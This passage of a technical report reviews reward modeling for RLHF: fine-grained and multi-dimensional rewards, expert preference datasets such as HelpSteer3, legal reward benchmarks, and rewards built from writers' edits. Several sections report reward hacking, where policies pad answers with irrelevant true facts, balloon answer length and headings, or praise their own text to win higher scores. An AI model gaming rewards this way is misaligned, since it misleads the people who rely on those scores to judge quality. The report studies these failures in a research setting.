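The first sum runs over the three reward models and the second over the units each one judges. The bracket equals 1 if token t is the last token of unit j and 0 otherwise. Rₖ(j) is reward model k's score for unit j. For relevance and facts, the score is +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The completeness score can take any value. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty for the token, where p and p₀ are its probabilities under the policy and the starting model.

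Suppose someone asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, and the policy generates this answer: "Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, and he was born in Nova Scotia. Arthur Meighen then held office without a break until 1926." The birthplace is true but irrelevant. The second sentence is false, because Meighen lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. If the reward models detect both faults and the completeness score is 0.5, the rewards before the KL penalty are as follows.

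| Token that receives the reward | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma after "1920" | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| Period after "Nova Scotia" | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Period after "1926" | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

Every other token receives only its KL penalty. The three rewards sum to 0.45. A whole-answer reward model might also give 0.45, but it would assign all of it to the last period, with no indication that the second sentence was worse than the first.

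When PPO computes a token's advantage, it also counts surprisingly high or low rewards later in the answer, multiplying their influence by λ for each token in between. The best λ in Wu and colleagues' search was 0.95 with fine-grained rewards and 0.99 with whole-answer rewards. Without other discounting, a surprise 20 tokens later counts for 36% of its size at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Frequent rewards therefore let the developers assign credit and blame to tokens closer to each reward.

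### Toxicity, long answers and translation

A separate experiment on toxic language best isolated the effect of reward timing. It needed no new labels because Perspective, an existing toxicity detector trained on millions of human annotations, scored the text GPT-2 wrote. One policy was rewarded for the low toxicity of its complete text. The other was rewarded after each sentence, by the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.60 and then to 0.55, the rewards are −0.10, −0.50 and +0.05. They sum to −0.55, which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The two policies therefore had the same training objective and differed only in when the rewards arrived.

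The most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity score of 0.081 with sentence rewards, 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.192 before training. The sentence-level policy also learned faster and wrote more fluently, as measured by another language model. But Perspective scored toxicity in both training and testing, so the sentence-level policy optimized that score better, but people may not find its text less toxic. The researchers also set the KL penalty three times as high for the whole-text policy to make fluency similar, although they observed that a higher penalty leaves more toxicity.

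On the long-form questions, workers compared 200 answers from the fine-grained policy with answers from a policy trained on whole-answer preferences. The fine-grained answers contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. They were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The policy trained on whole-answer preferences produced more irrelevant text than the model had before reinforcement learning.

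The workers' overall judgments were closer. They preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other in 24.5% (49), a gap that chance could easily produce. The policy trained directly on overall preferences still failed to win on them, which is notable, but it was a weak baseline because its reward model was right 57% of the time.

Translation uses a version of this method that is closer to expert work. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) describes annual evaluations in which professional translators mark each faulty passage and classify its severity. The scoring deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage that fails to translate the source at all. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos, Almeida and colleagues rewarded each word of a translation using an automatic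 metric that predicts such marks. On short texts, two professional translators rated the results about the same as those from sentence-level rewards. In a second human evaluation that included longer texts, word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, with larger gains on longer inputs.

The severity scale also mattered, since one that experts designed for grading is evidently not always a good reward. On the team's main automatic measures, using the translators' own penalties as rewards did not improve on supervised training, but using a gentler scale, from 8 for a correct word to 1 for a critical error, did. Ramos and colleagues attribute unstable learning with the original scale to its abrupt jumps.

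### Rewards that compete

The three reward models in Fine-Grained RLHF conflicted with each other. The factual reward rose throughout training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered, until the three reached a balance. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall. Adding background makes an answer more complete, but some of it will look irrelevant.

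The team varied the weight for relevance while keeping the weights for facts and completeness fixed, and this shifted the balance among the three. In the table, relevance and facts are the shares of units that the reward models classified as error-free, and completeness is an average score.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
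| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Wu and colleagues present this as a way to customize a model for different users. It also requires someone to choose the weights, which the annotations do not determine.

The formula helps explain the lengths because rewards add up over the answer. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas earns 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, a net gain of 0.2. At a relevance weight of 0.4 the gain shrinks to 0.1, and without the relevance model it is 0.5. When the researchers removed that model, average length rose from 102 to 179 as the policy copied large parts of the passages, and the completeness score nearly tripled. Removing the fact model instead produced short, direct answers with many invented facts.

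Some of the conflict may come from the labels. The team looked at 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model and the workers disagreed, and all 20 contained background information. How much background an answer needs is partly a matter of taste, but when a worker marks background as an error, the label doesn't show that.

### LexReward: style, elements and reasoning in legal answers

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions. Style covers precise terminology, objective wording and sentence construction. Elements are the parties, facts, statutes and decision that an answer should include. Chain covers the reasoning, whose steps should be in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. Legal experts helped develop this scheme from their own knowledge and the errors they found when comparing models' answers with reference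 answers.

The experts defined the criteria but did not label the training data. A program scored style by comparing each answer with 1,000 real court judgments on statistics such as sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the elements without seeing a reference answer. Fixed rules scored the chain of reasoning where the task prescribed the steps, and the language model scored it elsewhere. Cai and colleagues then paired higher-scoring with lower-scoring answers and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for each dimension. These reward models learned to predict how software applies experts' criteria, and the team reports no test of whether lawyers agree with the scores.

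Unlike Fine-Grained RLHF, LexReward splits quality by dimension but not by position, so each reward model gives the whole answer one score. The team trained a separate policy for each dimension, first on 1,000 high-scoring answers and then with GRPO on another 1,000 questions. For comparison, they ran GRPO with conventional rewards, using overlap with a reference text for style and correctness of the final answer for the other two dimensions.

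| Dimension and test | Before GRPO | GRPO with conventional reward | GRPO with LexReward's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, out of 10 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Elements, average of five tasks | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Chain, overall score | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The result for elements is the most convincing, because those tasks have answer keys. The reward model had no access to the keys, yet correct predictions of prison terms rose from 46.8% to 56.7%. The gains in style and reasoning are harder to interpret. Half of the style score measures statistical similarity to real judgments, which the style reward also measured, and the reasoning score, which GPT-4o assigned, rose by less than half a point.

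Cai and colleagues attribute the benefit to dividing the reward into dimensions. Their experiments do not isolate this effect, because they did not train a policy on a single overall legal score for comparison. Their ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, used the original scores to pick the best of several answers, with either one criterion or all the criteria in a dimension. It did not involve reinforcement learning.

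For elements, the answers picked using all four criteria scored 60.3, those picked using statutes alone scored 60.0, and those picked using parties alone scored 49.6, the same as a random pick. For the chain of reasoning, all criteria together scored 47.8 and completeness alone scored 47.4. Combining criteria avoided the risk of relying on a bad one but scored only slightly higher than the best one alone. A general-purpose reward model also picked better answers for elements than LexReward's own specialized one.

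Training separate policies also avoids the conflict that Wu and colleagues found, because no policy has to satisfy two dimensions at once. Cai and colleagues tried to merge the three reward models by adding together the changes training had made to each one's parameters. The merged model was nearly as accurate as the specialist model on elements, but accuracy on style fell from 81.8% to 69.8%, and on reasoning it was only slightly better than chance. They call combining the dimensions an open problem. Anyone with ratings on several dimensions faces it, including researchers who have experts rate philosophical arguments on seven.

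### Do more reward models mean more targets?

Every reward model has blind spots, so training against three of them may give the policy more to exploit. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also shows that when rewards are added together, GRPO favors whichever varies most. If one reward's standard deviation across the answers to a prompt is ten times another's, and the two are unrelated, it accounts for about 99% of the variance in their sum, even with equal weights. The policy can then neglect the other reward almost entirely. The paper proposes putting the rewards on the same scale before adding them.

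The components of a reward can also stop being useful at different levels. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 on dialogue with two automatic rewards. Raising either reward beyond a certain level made the text worse on other measures, and the best levels for the pair differed from those for each reward alone. They therefore let the weights change during training so that each reward reached its useful level without exceeding it. Finding those levels requires a trusted measure of quality, which is scarce on open-ended tasks.

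*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges detailed scoring. Its reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between an answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reward reduced false claims in long answers to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward based on the share of correct claims. Scores on a general test of answer quality fell by 1.4% with the simple reward and 22.8% with the detailed one. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a policy earn more reward through changes in style that mislead the checker.

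However, their detailed reward was one average for the whole answer, so the experiment did not test rewards assigned to the faulty sentence. With the simple reward, if every sampled answer to a prompt contains an error, all of them receive 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing about which answer was least wrong.

Other evidence favors splitting the reward. Go (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score several named features of an answer, then fitted a simple formula that combined the scores to predict preferences. The resulting model was less prone to overoptimization than a standard reward model.

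Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, because they added rewards one at a time. The three rewards, all automatic, were for the share of correct claims (precision), the number of correct claims (detail), and whether a language model preferred the answer to one from a reference model (relevance). In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

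| Rewards | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When rewarded only for precision, the policy began to include true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said almost nothing about him and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward made this worse, because irrelevant facts raised both scores. Adding the relevance reward instead largely stopped it, but a high weight on detail brought it back.

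The objection holds for only some additional rewards. A second reward model makes exploitation worse if it rewards the same shortcut as the first, and limits it if it penalizes that shortcut. Wu and colleagues' relevance model penalized the shortcut, so removing it made the shortcut earn more reward, even though the policy had fewer reward models to exploit.

This protection depends on knowing the shortcut in advance. Developers of factual question-answering systems could guess that a policy would pad its answers with true statements. Shortcuts are harder to foresee in counseling, as Baldo and colleagues found when their second policy learned new ones.

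## Preferences from specialists in science, code and languages

Fine-Grained RLHF relied on 15 workers who marked errors by hand. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA used the simpler method of having people choose between whole answers. It divided the work among more than 6,400 people, many of whom needed a relevant degree, job or language skill. The resulting dataset has 40,476 comparisons, which anyone may use, even commercially.

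### Recruitment and instructions

| Field | Samples | Requirement for annotators | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No particular expertise | 8.7% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 19.4% |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 3.6% |

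Two contractors recruited the annotators: Translated for the multilingual samples and Scale AI for the rest. An undergraduate degree in a related field could be enough, according to *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on written feedback for the same prompts. Multilingual annotators had to know the language but not the subject.

The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Annotators rated both answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. Annotators were instructed to put helpfulness first, then correctness and clarity, and to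 lean slightly toward the shorter answer if they saw no difference. Even so, the preferred answers were longer on average in every field.

The guidelines also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, including questions from people who felt depressed or suicidal, and prompts that needed more than 2,000 words. As a result, the dataset is broad but doesn't cover counseling or long fiction.

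### Disagreement and discarded data

Three to five people independently judged each sample on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The NVIDIA team kept the three judgments closest to each other and dropped the sample if those differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. Samples with a final score of 0 stayed in the public dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

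The public description of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset includes a comparison of two JavaScript programs for scrambling a sentence. Three annotators scored the pair −1, −3 and −2, for an overall score of −2. In written feedback on the winning program, one annotator called the code fully correct and another said it inserted the wrong letter. Choosing the winner was still easy because the other program left out that step.

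NVIDIA writes that it removed "a substantial proportion" of the initial data but gives no figure. The closest guide is the previous dataset, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) filtered by nearly the same rules in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They dropped 10% of the tasks for disagreement, and 22% of the remainder ended in a tie, so about 30% of the tasks were not used to train the reward model.

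Filtering also raised the apparent agreement. In the earlier dataset, weighted kappa was 0.49 for the raw judgments, 0.84 after the team removed outliers and disputed tasks, and 0.88 after they also removed ties. For the newer dataset they report only the filtered value, 0.89. Part of the increase is automatic, because keeping the most similar votes produces some agreement even when people vote at random. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three will always pick the same one. The 0.89 therefore measures how consistent the published labels are rather than how far specialists agree.

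The companion paper defends the practice by reporting that outliers tended to be mistaken when the team inspected them. This is plausible for code, where one annotator may miss a bug that the others see. But the same rule could discard the strictest psychiatrist's ratings as errors. The NVIDIA team also suggests that large disagreement may mean a task was "overly subjective", but a developer who wants to train on open-ended tasks needs labels for those cases.

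### Training a score and training a judge

The scalar reward models started from Meta's chatbot Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team trained them with the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplied by 1 if the preferred answer was slightly better, 2 if it was better and 3 if it was much better. If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. Unlike the margin Meta used for Llama 2, this formula does not require a wider gap between the scores when the preference is stronger.

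The generative reward models write an analysis of both answers, rate the helpfulness of each, and place the pair on a six-point scale of preference. The team trained them with GRPO, where the reward is the negative of the total difference between the model's numbers and the annotators'. A judgment that misses one rating by a point and the comparison by a point earns −2, and a perfect one earns 0. The reward doesn't depend on the written analysis, so a model can earn full reward even if its reasons don't resemble the specialists'.

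In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a model trained to write out the annotators' justifications before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed form.

The team tested the newer models on two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is also longer or has more headings, bold text and lists. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The best published results for reward models had been 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench.

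| Reward model and training data | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, English (general, STEM and code) | 92.1% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Scalar, multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Scalar, all data | 89.4% | 71.9% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Generative, multilingual | 90.7% | 75.1% | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| Generative, all data | 91.2% | 71.2% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

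Averaging 32 written judgments raised the best generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But each written judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, so the team used scalar models for reinforcement learning.

These results were among the best in 2025, but they do not show which reward models are best in late 2026. Benchmarks of this kind quickly stop distinguishing the top models. The NVIDIA team had already abandoned the original RewardBench because top models scored above 95%, and researchers have since replaced it with the harder RewardBench 2.

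A reward model trained only on the code specialists' labels was less accurate on JudgeBench's small set of coding problems (54.8%) than one trained only on the STEM specialists' labels (66.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions told code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. JudgeBench counts only correctness, so a low score can mean that the specialists applied a different standard rather than that they judged badly.

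### Ratings or pairwise choices?

Developers planning to hire experts have to decide whether to ask for ratings, choices or both. Most datasets can't be used to compare the two, because those with ratings and those with choices contain different answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators gave both kinds of label for the same answers, so the team could train otherwise similar models on each.

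| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0% |
| Predict all five ratings | 92.4% |
| Pairwise choices, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Pairwise choices, with Llama 2's margin | 91.5% |
| Pairwise choices, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |

Neither format was clearly better, since the gap between 93.0% and 92.7% could easily be chance on a test of 2,985 tasks. Discarding the strength of preference, as most developers do, lowered accuracy by more than the difference between the formats. Using both kinds of label worked best, and exaggerating the change that the second stage made to the model's parameters raised accuracy slightly further, to 94.1%.

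The combination probably helped because annotators' choices show differences that a coarse scale misses. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. Ratings have the advantage of a fixed meaning. On the team's scale from 0 to 4, a predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the other answers are, so a developer can discard all answers below a fixed standard. The final Bradley–Terry model's scores, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, had no such fixed meaning. This advantage matters less in reinforcement learning, which uses only relative rewards.

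The experiment is limited because annotators rated both answers just before choosing between them, and the two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.90. People who compare answers without first rating them might choose differently. The team also found in early tests that pairs derived from ratings trained weaker models than pairs that annotators had compared directly, which is a reason to collect choices even when ratings are available.

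### Better benchmark scores, longer answers

The team then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three scalar reward models, including the best one from the HelpSteer2 work. They used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, sampling four answers to each prompt and subtracting the average reward of the other three from each answer's reward. The resulting advantage is 4/3 of the difference between the answer's reward and the average of all four. They tested the trained models on three public prompt sets, with language models judging the answers.

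| Reward model | Its RM-Bench accuracy | Policy on MT Bench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench | Average answer on WildBench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,790 |
| English | 79.9% | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 13,133 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 3,607 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7% | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 4,154 |

All three policies improved on every benchmark, and the English reward model produced the largest gains. The policy trained with it raised its score on WildBench's creative tasks from 55.5 to 65.0. But that policy's answers became about three and a half times as long and averaged almost ten headings each, up from fewer than one. In the reward model's training data, preferred answers were only 9–19% longer than rejected ones.

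Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy exploited this preference for longer answers. When someone asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as plain text, the starting model supplied a tune and a short explanation. The trained policy added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. It also called the final note a whole note, although its own definitions made it a half note. The team argues that beginners may welcome the extra material and that readers can skip what they don't need. That may be true of some requests, but the team reports no human evaluation of these policies, and a language model that judges the answers may also favor longer ones. One run with a higher learning rate collapsed after about 140 steps.

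### Do general preferences transfer to law?

HelpSteer3 excluded requests for legal advice, so a separate test is needed to establish whether general reward models can judge legal work. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) provides one, with 1,331 pairs of answers, mainly to Chinese legal tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics based on reference answers. Software scored the candidate answers, and the team kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed about which answer was better.

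Claude Opus 4.7, a general model given only a prompt with instructions, was right on 86.9% of pairs. Among specially trained reward models, the best generative one scored 78.3% and the best scalar one scored 78.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the most robust choice. Size explains part of the gap, since both reward models have only about eight billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, a general model of that size, scored 75.7%, less than either. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal tasks, scored 74.7%, so skill at legal work did not make it a better judge.

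The top score may also be close to the limit set by human agreement. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other 83.9% of the time when neither called a tie. That figure is rough because the sample contains fewer than 70 pairs, but at this level of agreement it is hard to tell a better judge from one that shares the annotators' habits.

The researchers then trained their own legal reward models on about 39,000 pairs, most of them from exam questions. For each question, GPT-5.2 scored six sampled answers against the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

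| Method | Starting from Qwen3-8B | Starting from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Scalar model trained on legal pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative model trained on legal pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Prompt plus the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Huang and colleagues describe the gains from training as limited and inconsistent. That description fits the stronger starting model, for which showing the judge the reference answer worked better than any training, but it understates the result for the weaker model, which gained about seven points from scalar training.

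No lawyer compared the answers in these training pairs. Legal knowledge enters only through the reference answers, much as experts' criteria entered LexReward only through software. References are far cheaper than human judgments, of which HelpSteer3, a dataset of about the same size, required more than 120,000. They work well where the law gives a definite answer. Giving GPT-4o a reference raised its accuracy on knowledge questions from 73.5% to 84.2%, but lowered it from 68.6% to 65.3% on legal writing, the most open-ended category. Qwen3-8B also got slightly worse on legal writing.

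A reference is only one good answer, so a judge that relies on it may penalize a sound argument that the reference's author did not think of. A lawyer who compares two drafts directly can give credit for that argument. This is a reason to expect direct labels to be worth paying for in legal writing, but Huang and colleagues did not test this by training a model on them.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

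LegalRewardBench scores predicted how well a reward model could pick from a few ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models each choose the best of four answers from the same small policy, on 50 questions from each of two other legal benchmarks. Ranking the models by the quality of their chosen answers gave almost the same order as LegalRewardBench, with a correlation of 0.98. This task is easier for a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the policy does not change, so it cannot adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

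In NVIDIA's reinforcement learning experiments, the multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but produced the smallest gains, while the HelpSteer2 model scored far lower and produced larger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because each policy trained on different prompts and the English one trained for over four times as many steps as the others. The training algorithm also matters. In the earlier work, a single reward model raised a policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with a version of REINFORCE.

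Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, which determines how strongly training favors each reply. Suppose two reward models rank the same four replies correctly. One gives them scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the third reply has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. The other gives 3, 2.9, 2.8 and −10, so the third reply has an advantage of about +3.1, almost as high as the best reply's +3.3. Both models are 100% accurate, but the second mostly trains the policy to avoid the worst reply.

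Rankings can also depend on the source of a benchmark's labels. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model came within about two points of a leading rival where people had supplied the labels, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had. Wang and colleagues suspect the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

A breakdown by type of error can be more useful than the average. The English reward model chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Before training, these figures could have helped predict that the policy trained with the English reward model would start to write at length. RM-Bench revealed this weakness because its answers vary in length and formatting by design. It does not test for the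 habits that a counseling policy might exploit, and Baldo and colleagues' accuracy figures did not reveal them either.

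## Professional writers' edits and published prose as a source of reward

HelpSteer3's annotators chose between finished answers and could not edit them. An editor who rewrites a clumsy sentence shows where the problem is, and presumably thinks the new version is better. The original and edited paragraphs therefore form a preference pair, even though nobody asked the editor to compare them.

### What the writers changed

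*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) introduced LAMP, a collection of professional writers' edits to AI-generated text. The researchers took 1,057 paragraphs from published work, mostly fiction in *The New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the instructions, in about 200 words per response. Eighteen writers with formal training then made 8,035 edits, about eight per response, and labeled each with one of seven faults. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless exposition (18%) and cliché (17%).

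Three of the writers edited the same paragraph, in which numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened the phrase to "The numbers stared back", another deleted it, and the third replaced it with a new image. All three removed the riddle simile, so despite their different fixes, each edit gives a reward model the same evidence that the simile was a flaw.

An edit might also make a paragraph worse. The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, but they were grading their own work. As a more independent check, 12 of them ranked versions of paragraphs they had not seen before: the original, a writer's edit and a language model's edit. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Labels that assume the edited text is better are therefore usually right, but some are wrong.

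### Training the writing-quality models

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on an expanded LAMP with 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training. Their best model started from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads text but does not write it. It learned two tasks:

- Given one paragraph, it predicted the writer's score. Because one writer's median score for unedited text was 7 and another's was 2, the researchers first put all the writers on a common scale. The loss was the squared error, so predicting 5 for a paragraph rated 7 costs 4, and predicting 6 costs 1.
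- Given two paragraphs, it predicted which was the edited one. The loss was cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty that Bradley–Terry training uses, but the model computed its prediction from the similarity of its internal representations of the two texts, not from the gap between their scores.

The team also trained versions of the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained on pairs alone was 57.6% accurate on their benchmark, while the version trained on pairs with written reasons for each preference was 70.2% accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated those reasons, using a few supplied by professional writers as examples. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 experiments, training a model to write annotators' justifications had slightly lowered accuracy.

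### A benchmark on which strong models scored near chance

Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into a Writing Quality Benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their best model, Pangram (a commercial detector of AI-written text), and two general models from OpenAI.

| Test set | What it compares | Writing-quality model | AI detector | GPT-4o | o3 |
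|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Noted authors and AI versions of the same content | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| LAMP | AI text, before and after editing by a writer or a model | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
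| LM Arena | Two AI answers, judged by ordinary users | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

Two other reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0%, which is near chance, but the judgments were not random. On the set that compared noted authors with AI, GPT-4o chose the author only 7.5% of the time, far below chance. In one example, a language model ranked an AI imitation above a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and praised the imitation's emotional depth.

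A model can score well on the benchmark by detecting AI text, without judging quality. Pangram, a detector that does not assess writing quality, averaged more than any general model because it was perfect wherever the choice was between a human and a machine. The writing-quality model's 99.8% on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes quality. Its results on LAMP, where two-thirds of the pairs compare two AI texts, are more convincing. So is its 67.3% on Style Mimic, where both texts are human, although o3 did equally well there without special training.

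The labels in Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic treat the established author's passage as the better one, though no one compared the texts. On LM Arena, where people chose between responses, the writing-quality model predicted their choices no better than chance. But those people were ordinary users, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that ordinary users and trained writers can have opposite tastes in fiction.

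### What a gap of one point means

To test the reward model directly, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of the two models trained on LAMP's edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision the reward model scored highest, with three writers judging each set.

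The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Since a random revision was only slightly better than no revision, most of the improvement came from using the reward model to select a revision. The model's scores matched the writers' preferences in 66% of all comparisons, and in 72.2% of those where the scores differed by more than one point.

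This model learned its scores by squared error, so a gap of 3 predicts that writers would rate the two texts three points apart, not how often they would choose the better one. The 72.2% is therefore only coincidentally close to the 73% that a Bradley–Terry model predicts for a gap of exactly 1. The rest of the curve doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Gap between scores | What Bradley–Terry would predict | Agreement with writers |
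|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 50–62% | 55% |
| More than 1 | More than 73% | 72.2% |
| More than 3 | More than 95% | 80% |

Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula would produce badly overconfident predictions at the top of the range. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their model well calibrated because agreement rises with the gap between scores. This helps developers identify which choices they can trust, but it is a weaker property than strict calibration. The writers ranked texts without rating them, so the results also can't show whether a paragraph that scores 7 deserves a 7.

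When the researchers applied a writer's edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 per edit, so the model does respond to single improvements. But when the scores of two different revisions are only 0.2 apart, the model's choice between them is barely better than chance.

### Selecting drafts and training on the score

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model only to select among revisions. Selection exploits a reward model's mistakes less than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of 20 drafts can make any given draft at most 20 times as likely as before, so if one draft in 10,000 contains a trick that earns an undeservedly high score, at most one selected draft in 500 will contain it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update can make the trick more common until it appears in most drafts.

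Experiments with other writing rewards show that this happens. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with GRPO against a scalar reward model spent 22% of its average answer explaining or praising its own text, compared with 10% for a model that learned from example answers. *RLMR* (2025) reports that training on a writing reward alone led to the highest scores from that reward model, but also to much longer answers that followed instructions less well. Baldo and colleagues used creative writing as their second test of reward hacking, with a reward model from LitBench, a dataset of story preferences. The 66% agreement with professionals is therefore evidence about using the scores to select text, and a policy trained against the same scores could do much worse.

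### Judges that favor machine prose

A general language model would be a cheaper source of reward than a panel of editors, but models newer than GPT-4o are still biased toward machine-written text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters scored the two groups similarly for novelty, giving the Reddit stories 3.03 out of 5 and the models' stories 3.18. A language model that wasn't told who wrote the stories gave them 4.20 and 4.90, respectively.

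The judge also gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. These scores would be useless as a training reward as well as biased, because a policy can't learn from tied scores. On the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise were almost unrelated to people's. The study used only one judge model, and the human authors were mostly amateurs, so it doesn't establish how judges score expert prose.

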